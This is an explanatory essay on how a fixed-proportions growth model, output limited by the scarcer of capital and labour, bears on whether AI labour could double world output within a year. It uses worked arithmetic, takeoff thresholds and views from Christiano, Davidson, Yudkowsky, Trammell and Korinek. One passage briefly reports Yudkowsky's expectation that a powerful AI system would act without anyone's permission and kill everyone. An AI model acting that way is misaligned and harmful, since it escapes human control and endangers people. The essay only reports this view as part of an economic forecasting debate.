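# Growth when output is limited by the scarcer of capital and labour: what happens to GDP if AI makes labour plentiful

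## What does Y = min(K, L) mean, and what counts as a fast takeoff?

In a fixed-proportions model of growth, the scarcer input limits how much an economy can produce. For example, a building firm with ten excavators and six drivers can use only six of the machines, because each needs one driver. Hiring a seventh driver would raise the firm's output by a sixth, but buying an eleventh excavator would not raise it at all. Once the firm has hired four more drivers, all ten machines are in use, and further hiring no longer raises output.

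The model applies the same reasoning to a whole economy, with all equipment and buildings in place of the excavators and all work in place of the drivers. AI systems that do people's jobs would add to the supply of labour, possibly very quickly, while most of the world's machines and buildings stayed the same. The rise in output would then depend on how much of the added labour the existing machines could use and how fast the economy could build more machines.

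### Inputs, output and units

A production function gives the output obtainable from given amounts of inputs. A country's output (Y) is its gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services it produces in a year, adjusted for inflation when years are compared. The sum of all countries' GDP is gross world product, or world output.

Capital (K) is the stock of equipment and structures used in production, such as excavators, factories, power lines, computers and robots. Labour (L) is work done by people or by AI systems that replace them. If an AI system drives an excavator, the driving counts as labour, and the excavator and the chips that run the system count as capital.

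Capital wears out. The depreciation rate (δ) is the share of the stock that wears out each year. The saving rate (s) is the share of output that the economy invests in new capital, including replacements for what has worn out. ("Saving" here has nothing to do with bank balances as such. It is output that goes into machines and buildings when people could have consumed it.) The stock therefore grows by investment minus wear, which Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives as the standard equation of growth models:

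dK/dt = sY − δK

Take a country with $300 billion of capital, $100 billion of yearly output, a saving rate of 25% and a depreciation rate of 5%. In a year it builds $25 billion of new capital, loses $15 billion to depreciation and ends up with $310 billion.

The shorthand Y = min(K, L), where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets, doesn't work if one reads it literally. Capital is a stock worth so many dollars and labour is a flow of work, and there is no sense in asking whether $2 million of machinery is smaller than six drivers. Both have to go into the same units first, and the natural unit is yearly output. The capital-output ratio (v) does this for capital: it is the number of dollars of capital needed for one dollar of yearly output, so K/v is the yearly output that the capital stock can support. For labour the simplest course is to measure L directly by the yearly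 output it can support when capital is sufficient. The model is then

Y = min(K/v, L)

If an excavator costs $200,000 and, with a driver, does $100,000 worth of digging a year, then v is 2. The firm's ten machines are worth $2 million and can support $1 million of output a year, but its six drivers can support only $600,000, so output is $600,000 and the firm is labour-limited. With twelve drivers, output would be $1 million and the firm would be capital-limited. The country above has a capital stock worth three years of output, so its v is 3 if all that capital is in use.

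### Complements and substitutes

Excavators and drivers are complements because each is of little use without the other. Two inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other, as a large crew with shovels can dig the same trench as one excavator. Most real production falls between these two cases. A firm short of excavators can run the ones it has on night shifts, and a firm short of drivers can buy bigger machines.

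Economists measure how easily one input can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution (σ). In the min model σ is 0, and no amount of extra labour makes up for a missing machine. When σ is between 0 and 1, the inputs are gross complements, so more labour helps somewhat but a shortage of capital eventually limits output. When σ is above 1, they are gross substitutes, and the plentiful input can keep replacing the scarce one. Ordinary growth models contain a softer version of the excavator problem. Davidson gives the example of adding machines to a fixed workforce until all the workers have their hands full and another machine raises output very little.

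How well AI can replace human workers is a separate question from how well labour, whether human or AI, can replace capital. The σ in this model describes the second. An AI system may be a perfect substitute for a human driver and still need an excavator. Much of the online argument about AI and growth is about the first question. In the discussion below the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, for instance, one commenter thinks that humans and AI systems will complement each other enough to slow the takeoff noticeably, and another thinks this effect is small enough to ignore. Knowing which of them is right would not tell us whether AI labour runs out of machines.

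### Where the min function comes from

The function is often named after Wassily Leontief, who assumed in his tables of what industries buy from each other that each unit of output takes fixed quantities of inputs. In growth theory, the usual starting point is a 1939 essay by the British economist Roy Harrod. He defined a "warranted" growth rate, at which businesses find that their investment was justified. It equals the saving rate divided by the capital-output ratio. Econlib's *Roy F. Harrod* gives the example of people who save 10% of their income in an economy with a ratio of four, which makes the warranted rate 2.5% a year. Harrod compared this with a "natural" rate, the fastest that output can grow given the growth of the workforce and technology. Domar (1946), in *Capital Expansion, Rate of Growth, and Employment*, independently arrived at a similar formula, and textbooks have paired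 the two names ever since.

Robert Solow (1956) writes the min function as Y = min(K/a, L/b) in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, the paper that displaced this approach, and labels it "the Harrod-Domar case". His a is the capital-output ratio v, and his b is the labour needed per unit of output, which equals 1 once labour is in output units. Solow also takes output net of depreciation, so his equation for the growth of capital has no δ. He explains that "the first bottleneck to be reached limits the rate of output".

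Solow worked through what happens when the labour force grows at a steady rate. If it grows faster than the warranted rate, capital per worker falls until capital limits output, and from then on unemployment keeps rising. If it grows more slowly, idle machinery piles up. The economy can keep both inputs fully in use only if the two rates happen to be equal, a condition Solow called a "knife-edge". He argued that the knife-edge follows from the dubious assumption of fixed proportions and goes away once producers can substitute labour for capital. He included the min function, the first of three examples in the paper, chiefly to show what was wrong with it.

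This was probably never Harrod's model. Halsmayer and Hoover (2013), in *Solow's Harrod*, compared Harrod's text with Solow's and concluded that Harrod used no production function. Harrod was writing about the tendency of economies to slip into recession over the medium run, and Solow read a theory of long-run growth into his work.

Solow gave the clearest early statement of the model while arguing against it. His objection deserves weight, but it concerns the long run. He complained that Harrod and Domar studied long-run problems with "the usual short-run tools". A fast takeoff takes a few years, and most of the machines and buildings in use during that time already exist, with designs that roughly fix how many people each one needs. Fixed proportions are easier to defend over that span than over the decades Solow had in mind. Solow also sketched a compromise, in which capital and labour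 can replace each other within a certain range of proportions, and beyond that range more of the plentiful input adds nothing. A large enough increase in AI labour could push such an economy out of the flexible range and back to the min function.

### Two thresholds for growth

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the usual test for takeoff speed in 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. The word "complete" matters because a year in which output doubles will normally fall within a four-year period in which it also doubles. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, reads the test as requiring the longer doubling to finish before the shorter one begins.

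Kokotajlo also extended the test to any length of time and found two apparent historical cases in which output doubled in some number of years without having doubled before in four times as many. World output seems to have doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, with no earlier doubling in as little as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, again with no earlier doubling in as little as four times the period. The estimates for such early dates are very rough. No period since 3000 BC qualifies, including the Industrial Revolution.

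A second threshold uses only the growth rate. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, and reports that his colleague Ajeya Cotra used a range of 20–30% to define transformative AI. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. Potlogea and Ho (2025) still used the 30% mark in *AI and explosive growth redux*.

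The thresholds are easier to compare as continuous growth rates, which treat growth as compounding at every instant. At a continuous rate g, output after T years is e^(gT) times what it was, so doubling in T years requires g = ln 2 / T, or about 0.693 / T. For comparison, Davidson's summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), reports that the world economy has grown about 3% a year since 1900.

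| | Doubling time | Growth over one year | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World economy since 1900 | about 23 years | 3% | 3.0% |
| Four-year doubling | 4 years | 18.9% | 17.3% |
| Explosive growth | 2.6 years | 30% | 26.2% |
| One-year doubling | 1 year | 100% | 69.3% |

An economy that settled at 30% growth would be growing explosively but would still count as a slow takeoff, because its output would double within four years and never within one. In a fast takeoff, output doubles in a single year, so the continuous growth rate must average at least 69.3% over that year, after averaging less than 17.3% over every four-year period that ended before it began.

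Suppose the growth rate rises by the same factor x every year. Growth over the coming year is then proportional to x − 1, and growth over the past four years is proportional, with the same constant, to 1 − x⁻⁴. The takeoff is fast if growth over the coming year is larger, which requires x to be above about 1.93. The growth rate would therefore have to nearly double each year. At the borderline, it would go from about 3.5% to 49% in four years, and to about 94% a year after that.

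Output can also double without any such climb. If the ten excavators have only four drivers and six more turn up on Monday, output is two and a half times as high by the end of the week, and then it stops rising. A world economy that did the same would pass the one-year test and count as a fast takeoff, even if growth then went back to 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu treat such a jump, caused by rapid automation, as a separate route to explosive growth and note that it may be temporary. In the min model, the jump can multiply output by at most K/v divided by current output. With six drivers at the start, that limit is 10/6, which is less than a doubling. For new labour alone to double world output, at least half of the world's capital would have to be idle for lack of workers.

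A recovery can produce the same growth figures without any new technology. In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed betting on a year of 10% world growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, wanted to exclude growth "on paper" that only made up for a pandemic. The four-year test has no such exclusion, but this hardly matters in practice because output would have to fall by about half before a recovery could affect the result.

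### Takeoff in GDP and takeoff in AI capability

"Takeoff" also has an older meaning, unrelated to GDP. According to Kokotajlo, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for AI's rise from minor to overwhelming influence, and called it fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Davidson uses a measure of capability closer to economics, the time between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He estimated this time at about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

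Either AI capability or GDP can rise suddenly while the other grows gradually. Yudkowsky expects world GDP to stay on trend while AI capability increases rapidly, because regulation and slow adoption keep new technology out of most of the economy until a system is powerful enough to act without anyone's permission. He expects that system to kill everyone, so on his view GDP never catches up. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes the opposite case, in which AI improves gradually but adds almost nothing to output until it is nearly good enough to transform the economy, and GDP then rises sharply.

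A reply to that post tests the claim with simple arithmetic, assuming that AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI went from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which together with ordinary human growth slightly more than doubled the total. AI output therefore has to grow by more than roughly a factor of three each year for the takeoff to be fast. The calculation leaves out capital by assuming that the machines and buildings needed for the extra work are available as soon as the AI is.

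Forecasters have also begun to treat faster AI progress and its effects on society as separate questions. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, first asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up more than threefold once AI matched top human researchers. It then asked whether such a speed-up would have extreme effects on society, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving in a year. On the GDP test itself, the 221 participants in Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) gave the slow outcome a 57% chance in April 2025.

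## What happens to growth when labour stops being scarce?

Plentiful labour may or may not speed up growth in the min model, depending on how much the economy invests and how much capital it needs for each dollar of output. The equation for the capital stock, K′ = sY − δK (where K′ is dK/dt), gives the growth rate in each of the model's two states.

### Growth in the two states

When labour is scarce, output equals L, so both grow at the same rate, g. Because L measures labour by the output it can support, g includes growth in both the number of workers and what each can produce. If the workforce grows 1% a year and each worker becomes 2% more productive a year, g is about 3%. The saving rate doesn't affect growth in this state, because the extra machines built when people save more have nobody free to run them.

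The economy stays labour-limited only if it builds machines fast enough. To equip all its workers it needs capital of vL, and that requirement grows at g. Investment has to provide this growth and also replace what wears out, so it must be at least (g + δ)K. With K equal to vY, the lowest saving rate that keeps capital in step with labour is

s = v(g + δ)

If people save less than this, capital falls behind the workforce and eventually becomes the scarce input. Output is then K/v, and the equation for the capital stock becomes K′ = sK/v − δK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital. Output grows at the same rate because it is a fixed fraction of capital:

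growth = s/v − δ

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) uses the same formula for an economy in which machines do all the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on physical production, starts from the similar premise that once AI has automated human labour, growth depends on how fast physical capital can reproduce itself.

### Capital can make more capital

Free machines and free labour have very different effects on growth, even though the min function treats its two inputs alike. If labour is scarce and machines become free, output is still L and still grows at g. If labour becomes free instead, output grows at s/v − δ, which does not depend on g.

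The difference comes from how each input grows. A country with more excavators, and drivers for them, produces more, and it can invest part of the increase in still more excavators. Human labour doesn't grow this way, because a country can't turn this year's output into more adult drivers by next year.

Solow writes in a footnote, "Here capital cannot be used to produce labor." He was explaining why his model could lack a balanced growth path even though a theorem he and Paul Samuelson published in 1953 seemed to guarantee one. The theorem assumed that every good helps produce every other good, which isn't true of labour in Solow's model. A robot that does a person's job partly restores that assumption, because the robot is capital that produces labour.

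Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use the same asymmetry to explain why past technology has tended to make workers more productive. Capital accumulates as output grows and labour does not, so labour tends to be the scarcer input, and inventors usually profit more from making workers more productive than from making machines more productive.

### Free labour with an unchanged saving rate

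Suppose that labour grows at 3% a year in the same country as before, with $300 billion of capital, $100 billion of yearly output, a v of 3 and 5% depreciation. For its capital to grow as fast as its labour, the country has to save 3 × (3% + 5%), or 24% of output. If it does, in a year it builds $24 billion of capital, loses $15 billion to depreciation and ends up with $309 billion, enough for $103 billion of output. By then its workers can also support $103 billion.

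Now suppose that unlimited free AI labour arrives at the start of that year and people go on saving 24%. The country still has $300 billion of capital, so it still produces $100 billion. It still adds $9 billion of capital net of wear, so a year later it produces $103 billion. Growth is still 3% (24%/3 − 5%). Before AI, labour and capital each set a limit on output, and both limits were rising at 3% a year. AI removes the labour limit, but the capital limit remains and still rises at 3%.

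(The figures for this country, here and below, are illustrative arithmetic and come from no published study. Free AI labour is also a simplification, since AI runs on computers and robots that somebody has to build.)

A large but limited addition of labour has the same result. Solow showed that when the saving rate is just high enough for capital to grow as fast as labour, the share of the workforce that is redundant at the start stays redundant. If AI multiplied this country's labour by ten overnight, nine tenths of it would have no machines to work with, and that would still be true a century later.

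Part of this result holds well beyond the min model. If an economy invests a share s of its output, capital grows at s × (Y/K) − δ, whatever the production function. AI can therefore speed up capital growth only by raising the saving rate or output per dollar of capital. With fixed proportions and no idle machines, additional labour does not raise output per dollar of capital, though it would if labour could partly replace machines.

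Trammell and Korinek reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They describe it as a robust finding that full automation of production would dramatically raise growth. In their simplest case, machines can produce everything without people, and each machine can build A machines a year. Output then grows rapidly unless people save a negligible share of it or A is very low. The country above has an A of one third and a saving rate of 24%, which most people would not describe as very low or negligible, and it still grows at 3%. Their conclusion holds across many production functions, but it depends on how much people reinvest and how productive the machines are. (They also expect companies to keep raising A once machines are the main input, in which case growth would speed up from year to year.)

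### How far more saving and cheaper capital could raise growth

Growth can rise above 3% in three ways. Idle machines can start working, people can save a larger share of income (s), or v can fall, so that each dollar of output needs less capital. The table covers changes in s and v, with free labour, no idle machines and 5% depreciation.

| Saving rate | v | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time | Compared with the thresholds |
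|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 3 | 3% | 23 years | no change |
| 60% | 3 | 15% | 4.6 years | just short of a four-year doubling |
| 100% | 3 | 28% | 2.4 years | explosive growth, slow takeoff |
| 24% | 1 | 19% | 3.6 years | slow takeoff |
| 60% | 1 | 55% | 1.3 years | explosive growth, slow takeoff |

Saving more raises growth only when labour is plentiful. If the country doubled its saving rate from 24% to 48% while labour was scarce, its capital would gradually rise to twice what its workers could use, and output would keep growing at 3%. With plentiful labour, the same change raises growth to 11%.

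None of the growth rates in the table is high enough for a fast takeoff. Doubling output within one year requires a continuous growth rate of 69.3%, so with 5% depreciation s/v has to reach about 0.743. Even if people invested everything they produced, v would have to be below about 1.35. It would have to be below 0.81 at a saving rate of 60%, and below 0.32 at a saving rate of 24%.

A saving rate of 100% is a theoretical limit, since people have to eat. Economists call the growth rate at that limit the von Neumann growth rate, which in this model is 1/v − δ.

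If growth went straight from 3% to 55%, the takeoff would be slow on the usual test but fast on one that uses longer periods. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's prediction of a slow takeoff also includes an eight-year doubling of output before the first two-year doubling. At 55% growth, output would double in well under two years without first having doubled in eight.

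A fall in v can also raise output immediately. If better management by AI tripled the output of existing machines, v would drop from 3 to 1 and the country's output would triple, which would be a fast takeoff if it happened within a year. If only new machines have the lower ratio, output doesn't jump, but growth still rises to the new rate at once. With a saving rate of 60%, the country would build $60 billion of new machines in the first year. These would add $60 billion of output, while wear on the old machines would reduce output by $5 billion, so output would grow by 55%.

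Few people, if any, seem to have argued in print that the min model by itself leads to a fast takeoff. The closest is the commenter who supplied the factor-of-three arithmetic in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. The commenter applies the same factor to "the perfect complements model", which may be a slip, because the arithmetic adds AI output to human output. The commenter also expects capital to grow more slowly than AI and thinks this will slow the takeoff significantly, partly because AI progress also requires new computers and large training runs, so doubling labour would not double research.

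One contributor to the forum discussion *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* is more optimistic, seeing a strong possibility that free skilled labour would let the capital stock grow at an unprecedented rate. In the min model, this can happen only if free labour also raises saving or lowers v, or if the economy was already saving more than it needed to equip its workers.

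### Idle machines

Suppose the country had been saving 36% of its output when labour was scarce. Its capital would have settled at $4.50 for each dollar of output, 50% more than its workers could use. When free labour arrives, the idle machines start up and output jumps by 50%. Output then grows at 36%/3 − 5%, or 7%, because saving no longer goes into idle machines.

A 50% jump in output reduces the further growth needed to double it. If the country then invested its entire output for a year, output would reach 1.99 times its original level. That is just short of a fast takeoff, even on assumptions that are about as favourable as they can be with a v of 3.

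It seems unlikely that so much capital stands idle for lack of workers, since a firm that can't find drivers usually stops buying excavators. More plausibly, equipment stands idle at night because people prefer to work during the day. An AI driver could run an excavator 24 hours a day instead of a human driver's eight, so the same machine would dig three times as much a year. The recorded ratio of capital to output would overstate v for such machines. They would also wear out sooner. If they lasted a third as long, v would be 1 and δ would be 15%, and growth at a saving rate of 24% would be 9% after the initial jump. This can't apply to all capital, because houses and power lines are already in use day and night.

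### Why people might save more

Holding saving at 24% is an odd assumption, because AI raises the return on capital. Before AI, the country built just enough machines for its workers, presumably because investors could see that any more would stand idle. An additional dollar of capital would have added nothing to output and would still have worn out. Once labour is free, an additional dollar of capital adds 1/v, or 33 cents, of output a year and loses 5 cents to wear, a net return of 28%. Investors who avoided building idle machines would presumably respond to this return by saving and investing more.

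The return also stays at 28% however much capital the country accumulates, because every new machine gets the labour it needs. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) suggests that savers need a net return of roughly 3–5% a year, and argues that capital grows without limit only if its return stays above that level forever. The article doubts that the return would stay that high in reality, because land or some other input may run short, but in the min model with free labour it does.

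Economists often predict the response of saving with the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey:

growth of consumption = (return − discount rate) / η

The discount rate measures impatience, or how much more people value consumption now than the same consumption a year later. η measures how quickly an additional dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With an η of 1.35, a 1% rise in consumption makes an additional dollar worth 1.35% less. People keep shifting consumption into the future until their impatience and this loss of value together cancel the return from waiting.

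With a discount rate of 2% and an η of 1.35, a return of 28.3% gives growth of (28.3% − 2%)/1.35, or about 19.5% a year. To grow that fast, the country has to save 3 × (19.5% + 5%), or about 74% of its output. Output would double in about 3.6 years, which meets the four-year threshold but falls short of explosive growth and far short of a one-year doubling.

The value of 1.35 is an assumption, but it fits the country's situation before AI quite well. At 3% growth, the rule gives a return of 2% + 1.35 × 3%, or about 6%. Owners of capital must therefore receive about 11% of the value of their machines each year, including 5% for wear. The machines are worth three years of output, so owners receive about 33% of output and workers receive the other 67%. Trammell and Korinek also use 33% for capital's present share. When AI labour becomes free, wages fall to zero and owners receive all output,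 so their net return rises from 6% to 28%.

The increase in growth therefore equals workers' former share of output divided by vη, which here is 0.67/(3 × 1.35), or 16.5 percentage points. Under the Ramsey rule, saving would stay at 24% only if η were about 8.8, in which case the owners of capital would already have been receiving all output before AI arrived.

Even raising η from 1 to 2 would cut growth from 26% to 13% and saving from 94% to 55% of output. If η is above about 1.5, output would take more than four years to double.

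Latham-Proença reports a published calculation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that gives a similar answer from different numbers. Korinek and Suh assume that each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year (a v of 2), with 10% depreciation, a discount rate of 4% and an η of 2. Growth settles at 18% a year, and people invest 56% of output. Latham-Proença uses the 18% as a benchmark for a fully automated economy, but warns that it is not an empirical estimate or a forecast. With a saving rate of 25% and depreciation of 5%, the same growth would require each dollar of capital to produce 92 cents of output a year, or a v of about 1.1.

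Faster depreciation would weaken the incentive to save. Economic Forces points out that rapid progress in AI makes last year's equipment obsolete, so investors need a higher gross return to offset the lost value. If δ in the example rose from 5% to 10%, the Ramsey rule would give growth of about 16%, and output would take 4.4 years to double. Obsolescence harms output less than physical wear does, because an obsolete excavator can still dig. Equipment also usually becomes obsolete because something better or cheaper has arrived, which means that v for new machines has fallen.

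### Why saving might not respond

The Ramsey calculation treats the whole country as one household that owns all the capital and plans far ahead. This household would cut its consumption from $76 billion to about $26 billion a year as soon as AI labour arrived, and would take more than five years to return to its old level. People might well refuse to cut back this much, particularly if they expected to be much richer soon anyway.

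Growth also depends on who receives the income. Trammell and Korinek note that a higher interest rate can raise or lower saving. They cite Andrew Berg and colleagues, who stress that people living mainly on capital income currently save a larger share of their income than people living mainly on wages. Suppose the owners of capital save half their income and workers save 11%. With a third of output going to the owners, the country saves 24% of its output. If wages disappear and the owners still save half their income, the country saves 50% and growth rises to 11.7%.

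A government could undo this effect by taxing the owners and giving former workers their old two thirds of output. If both groups kept their saving habits, the country would again save 24% and grow at 3%. Voters would have strong reasons to demand such a transfer, since people without capital would otherwise have no income.

Saving could even fall. Trammell and Korinek also cite models by Jeffrey Sachs, Laurence Kotlikoff and others in which retirees own most of the capital and prefer to spend their income. If the country saved less than 15% of its output, it would not replace the machines that wore out, and output would shrink despite unlimited free labour.

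They do give one argument that lower saving can't hold growth back forever. If the productivity of machines keeps rising at a steady rate, so does the return to capital. With a constant η, people then can't cut their saving fast enough to stop growth from speeding up. Only an η that rises without limit as people get richer could stop it. The argument assumes that machines keep improving, so it doesn't cover the case where v stays at 3, and it applies more to the long run than to the first few years after AI arrives.

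Even if people wanted to save 74% of their income at once, the economy might not be able to build that many machines. The min model leaves out this limit because it has a single good that people can either eat or install in a factory, whereas a real bakery can't make excavators. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI automation, includes adjustment costs that make it expensive to expand either computing equipment or other capital quickly.

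The example gives a rough idea of how long this could take. Before AI, 24% of the country's capital makes machines and the rest makes consumer goods. Suppose neither kind can do the other's work, and the country uses every new machine to make more machines. Machine-making capital then grows at 28% a year, while the capital that makes consumer goods wears away at 5%. Total output at first grows at the old 3%, because the country can't build more machines in the first year than it did before. Machine-making capital takes about six and a half years to reach 74% of the total, and output roughly doubles in that time. If every factory could switch overnight, output would double in 3.6 years.

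## What if AI labour arrives gradually and has to be built?

AI labour will probably grow over several years and require spending on computers and robots. If there were always enough machines, takeoff speed would depend on how quickly AI labour multiplied. Once AI does most of the work, the cost of AI labour limits how fast the economy can grow.

### The tripling threshold

Suppose first that there are always enough machines, so output equals total labour. Human labour stays constant, AI can do every kind of work, and AI labour multiplies by m each year. When AI labour is a times human labour, output is 1 + a times what people could produce alone. A year later it is 1 + ma times as much. Output therefore doubles over the year if

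1 + ma = 2(1 + a), which gives a = 1/(m − 2)

If AI labour triples every year, a is 1, and if it quadruples, a is one half. If it only doubles, total output never quite doubles in a year, because human labour isn't growing.

Growth speeds up all along this path, so the fastest complete four-year period before the one-year doubling is the one immediately before it. The takeoff is slow if output at least doubled over those four years.

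| AI labour multiplies each year by | AI labour when the first one-year doubling starts | Rise in output over the preceding four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% of human labour | 2.85-fold | slow |
| 3 | 100% of human labour | 1.98-fold | fast, barely |
| 4 | 50% of human labour | 1.50-fold | fast |

The boundary is about 2.97. If human output also grows 3% a year, more of the doubling happens early and the boundary rises to about 3.2.

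Even the slow case would feel abrupt. With m at 2.5, output grows 7%, 17%, 36% and 67% in the four years before the first year in which it doubles. With m at 3, it grows 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%.

The tripling threshold and the factor-of-three arithmetic come from the same comment below *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. The commenter is almost certainly Christiano. The comment mentions the commenter's own earlier post, which gave fast takeoff a 30% chance on the four-year test. Astral Codex Ten credits Christiano with the 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds", which used that test and gave odds of about one in three. The comment looks back on that post, so it must have been written after 2018.

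The threshold depends on people and AI being perfect substitutes. If they were perfect complements, whichever was scarcer would limit output. Output would rise by a factor of m each year while AI was scarcer, then stop rising once there was as much AI labour as human labour, and there would be no threshold at a factor of three.

In the comment, Christiano raises his probability of a fast takeoff to 40–50%, with almost all of it on outcomes close to the boundary. He thinks AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, which by simple arithmetic would make the takeoff fast, but he expects several things to slow it down. People and AI working together should produce more than the sum of what each could alone, so some of the gains would arrive while AI was still weak, spreading growth over more years. He gives about a 30% chance that one such effect, AI's ability to handle short tasks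 well before long ones, would by itself make the takeoff clearly slow. Besides the shortage of capital, he mentions that researchers get in each other's way when more of them work on a problem at once. He also notes that part of AI's current growth comes from rapidly rising investment, which becomes harder to scale up once it reaches tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

He also gives reasons why takeoff could be faster. Few people work on AI research, but most AI systems might. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress would speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. The economic return to running more AI systems was also very small when he wrote, and he expects it eventually to at least match the return to adding people. AI's contribution to output could therefore grow faster than the computing power behind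 it.

Christiano thinks the biggest question is how much revenue AI earns before it transforms the economy. If that revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year, he considers a slow takeoff very likely. In reply, another participant sketches a slow takeoff in which AI's economic value doubles every year and world output goes from about $100 trillion to $200 trillion in 2033. These two assumptions conflict if AI output adds to human output, because doubling only the AI part less than doubles the total.

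### The same path with a limited number of machines

The country from the previous section has $300 billion of machines and a v of 3, so its machines can support $100 billion of output a year. Suppose its human workers can also support $100 billion, and AI labour triples every year. As AI labour arrives, people save more to equip it, up to 60% of output. At that saving rate, capital grows 15% a year.

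Output can keep up with labour only until labour is growing 15% a year, which happens when AI labour is about 16% of human labour. After that, the supply of machines limits output. About 20 months later, AI labour equals human labour, and the one-year doubling should begin. The country now has enough labour for $200 billion of output but only enough machines for $149 billion. A year later, it has enough labour for $400 billion but only enough machines for $173 billion, so output has risen by 16% while labour has doubled.

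Even if the country saved all its output, it could not double that output from $200 billion to $400 billion in a year, because doing so would take another $600 billion of machines. Investors who expected the AI could build machines in advance, but raising output from $100 billion to $400 billion would take $900 billion of machines, or nine years of the country's entire output before AI.

Once machines limit output, it doesn't matter to output whether AI labour triples or grows thirtyfold each year. Faster growth only makes machines run short sooner. If saving stays at 24%, they run short immediately.

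The tripling threshold is decisive only if capital can grow very fast. With a v of 0.5 and a saving rate of 60%, capital could grow at a continuous rate of 115% a year, slightly faster than AI labour that triples every year (110%). The economy would then never run short of capital, and its takeoff speed would depend on m.

### When AI labour costs something

AI labour needs computers and robots, which use investment that could otherwise go to excavators and factories. So far we have ignored this cost. The AI labour cost (c) is the dollar value of the computers and robots needed to supply the labour for one dollar of yearly output. For example, if an excavator that does $100,000 worth of digging a year needs a robot driver costing $30,000, c is 0.3.

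Let H be human labour, measured by the output it can support. To produce Y, the economy needs vY of ordinary machines. People supply H of the labour, and AI has to supply the remaining Y − H, which takes c(Y − H) of computers and robots. Total capital is therefore

K = vY + c(Y − H)

and solving for output gives

Y = (K + c × H)/(v + c)

This holds once the country has enough machines to equip all its people. Until then, it has no use for robots. As capital accumulates, human labour becomes a small part of the total, and output approaches K/(v + c). Each additional dollar of output now requires v dollars of machines and c dollars of AI, so growth approaches

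s/(v + c) − δ

With a v of 3, a saving rate of 60% and 5% depreciation, growth is 15% if AI labour is free. It falls to 13% if c is 0.3, and to 5% if c is 3. Once c reaches 4.5, growth is no higher than the old 3%, because v + c is then 0.60/(0.03 + 0.05) = 7.5.

AI labour that costs more than this can still make the country richer. Suppose c is 6, human labour grows 3% a year and people save 60% of their income. The country builds robots until output is four times what its people could produce without them. Output then grows at 3% again, because investment is just enough to maintain that ratio.

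If people keep saving only 24%, the country builds no AI labour. Its investment is just enough to equip its growing human workforce, so money spent on a robot would leave a person without a machine.

The formula assumes that AI wears out as slowly as other capital. If computers and robots last only three years while other machines still wear out at 5% a year, growth at a saving rate of 60% falls to about 11% with a c of 0.3. Growth then exceeds 3% only if c is below about 1, compared with 4.5 before. An economy with a c of 3 could not replace its robots as they wore out unless people still did much of the work.

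Once AI is already cheap, making it cheaper adds little to growth. Cutting c from 0.3 to 0.03 raises growth from 13% to just under 15%, because nearly all the investment was already going into ordinary machines.

### When robots are worth building

Trammell and Korinek study a similar economy, in which capital can be either equipment, which complements labour, or robots, which replace it. Equipment and labour can partly replace each other in their model, unlike in the min model. A robot that does one worker's job costs 1/θ, and people start building robots once

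K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

Here L is the number of workers and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of equipment. As each worker gets more equipment, an extra dollar of it adds less output, while labour becomes more valuable. Eventually an extra dollar adds more output when spent on robots than on more equipment. If α is a third, this happens when the equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot.

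Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. From these figures, a robot worker would be worth building at any price below about $850,000. The min model gives almost the same answer. With a v of 3, each worker produces about $141,000 a year and earns 67% of it, or about $95,000. A robot that replaces the worker saves that wage. Each year, its owner needs about 11% of its price to cover wear and the 6% return that capital earned before AI. The robot therefore breaks even at a price of about $860,000, or a c of about 6.

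Once people are building robots, output is proportional to K + L/θ in Trammell and Korinek's model and to K + c × H in the min model. In both models, human workers count as additional capital, valued at the price of the robots that could replace them.

Cheaper robots raise output per dollar of capital much more in Trammell and Korinek's model than in the min model. With an α of a third, a tenfold fall in the price of robots multiplies it by about 4.6 in Trammell and Korinek's model, once human labour is a small part of the total. In the min model, the fall in c from 0.3 to 0.03 raises it by about 9%.

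Trammell and Korinek also conclude that full automation would eventually happen even without cheaper robots, because as long as machines that do all work can be built at some price, rising wages will make them profitable. The min model supports this, but the effect on growth may take much longer to appear. Suppose a robot's price stays fixed while the output of each worker, human or robot, rises 2% a year. Then c falls about 2% a year and takes around 14 years to go from 6, where robots become profitable, to 4.5, where they start to raise long-run growth at a saving rate of 60%.

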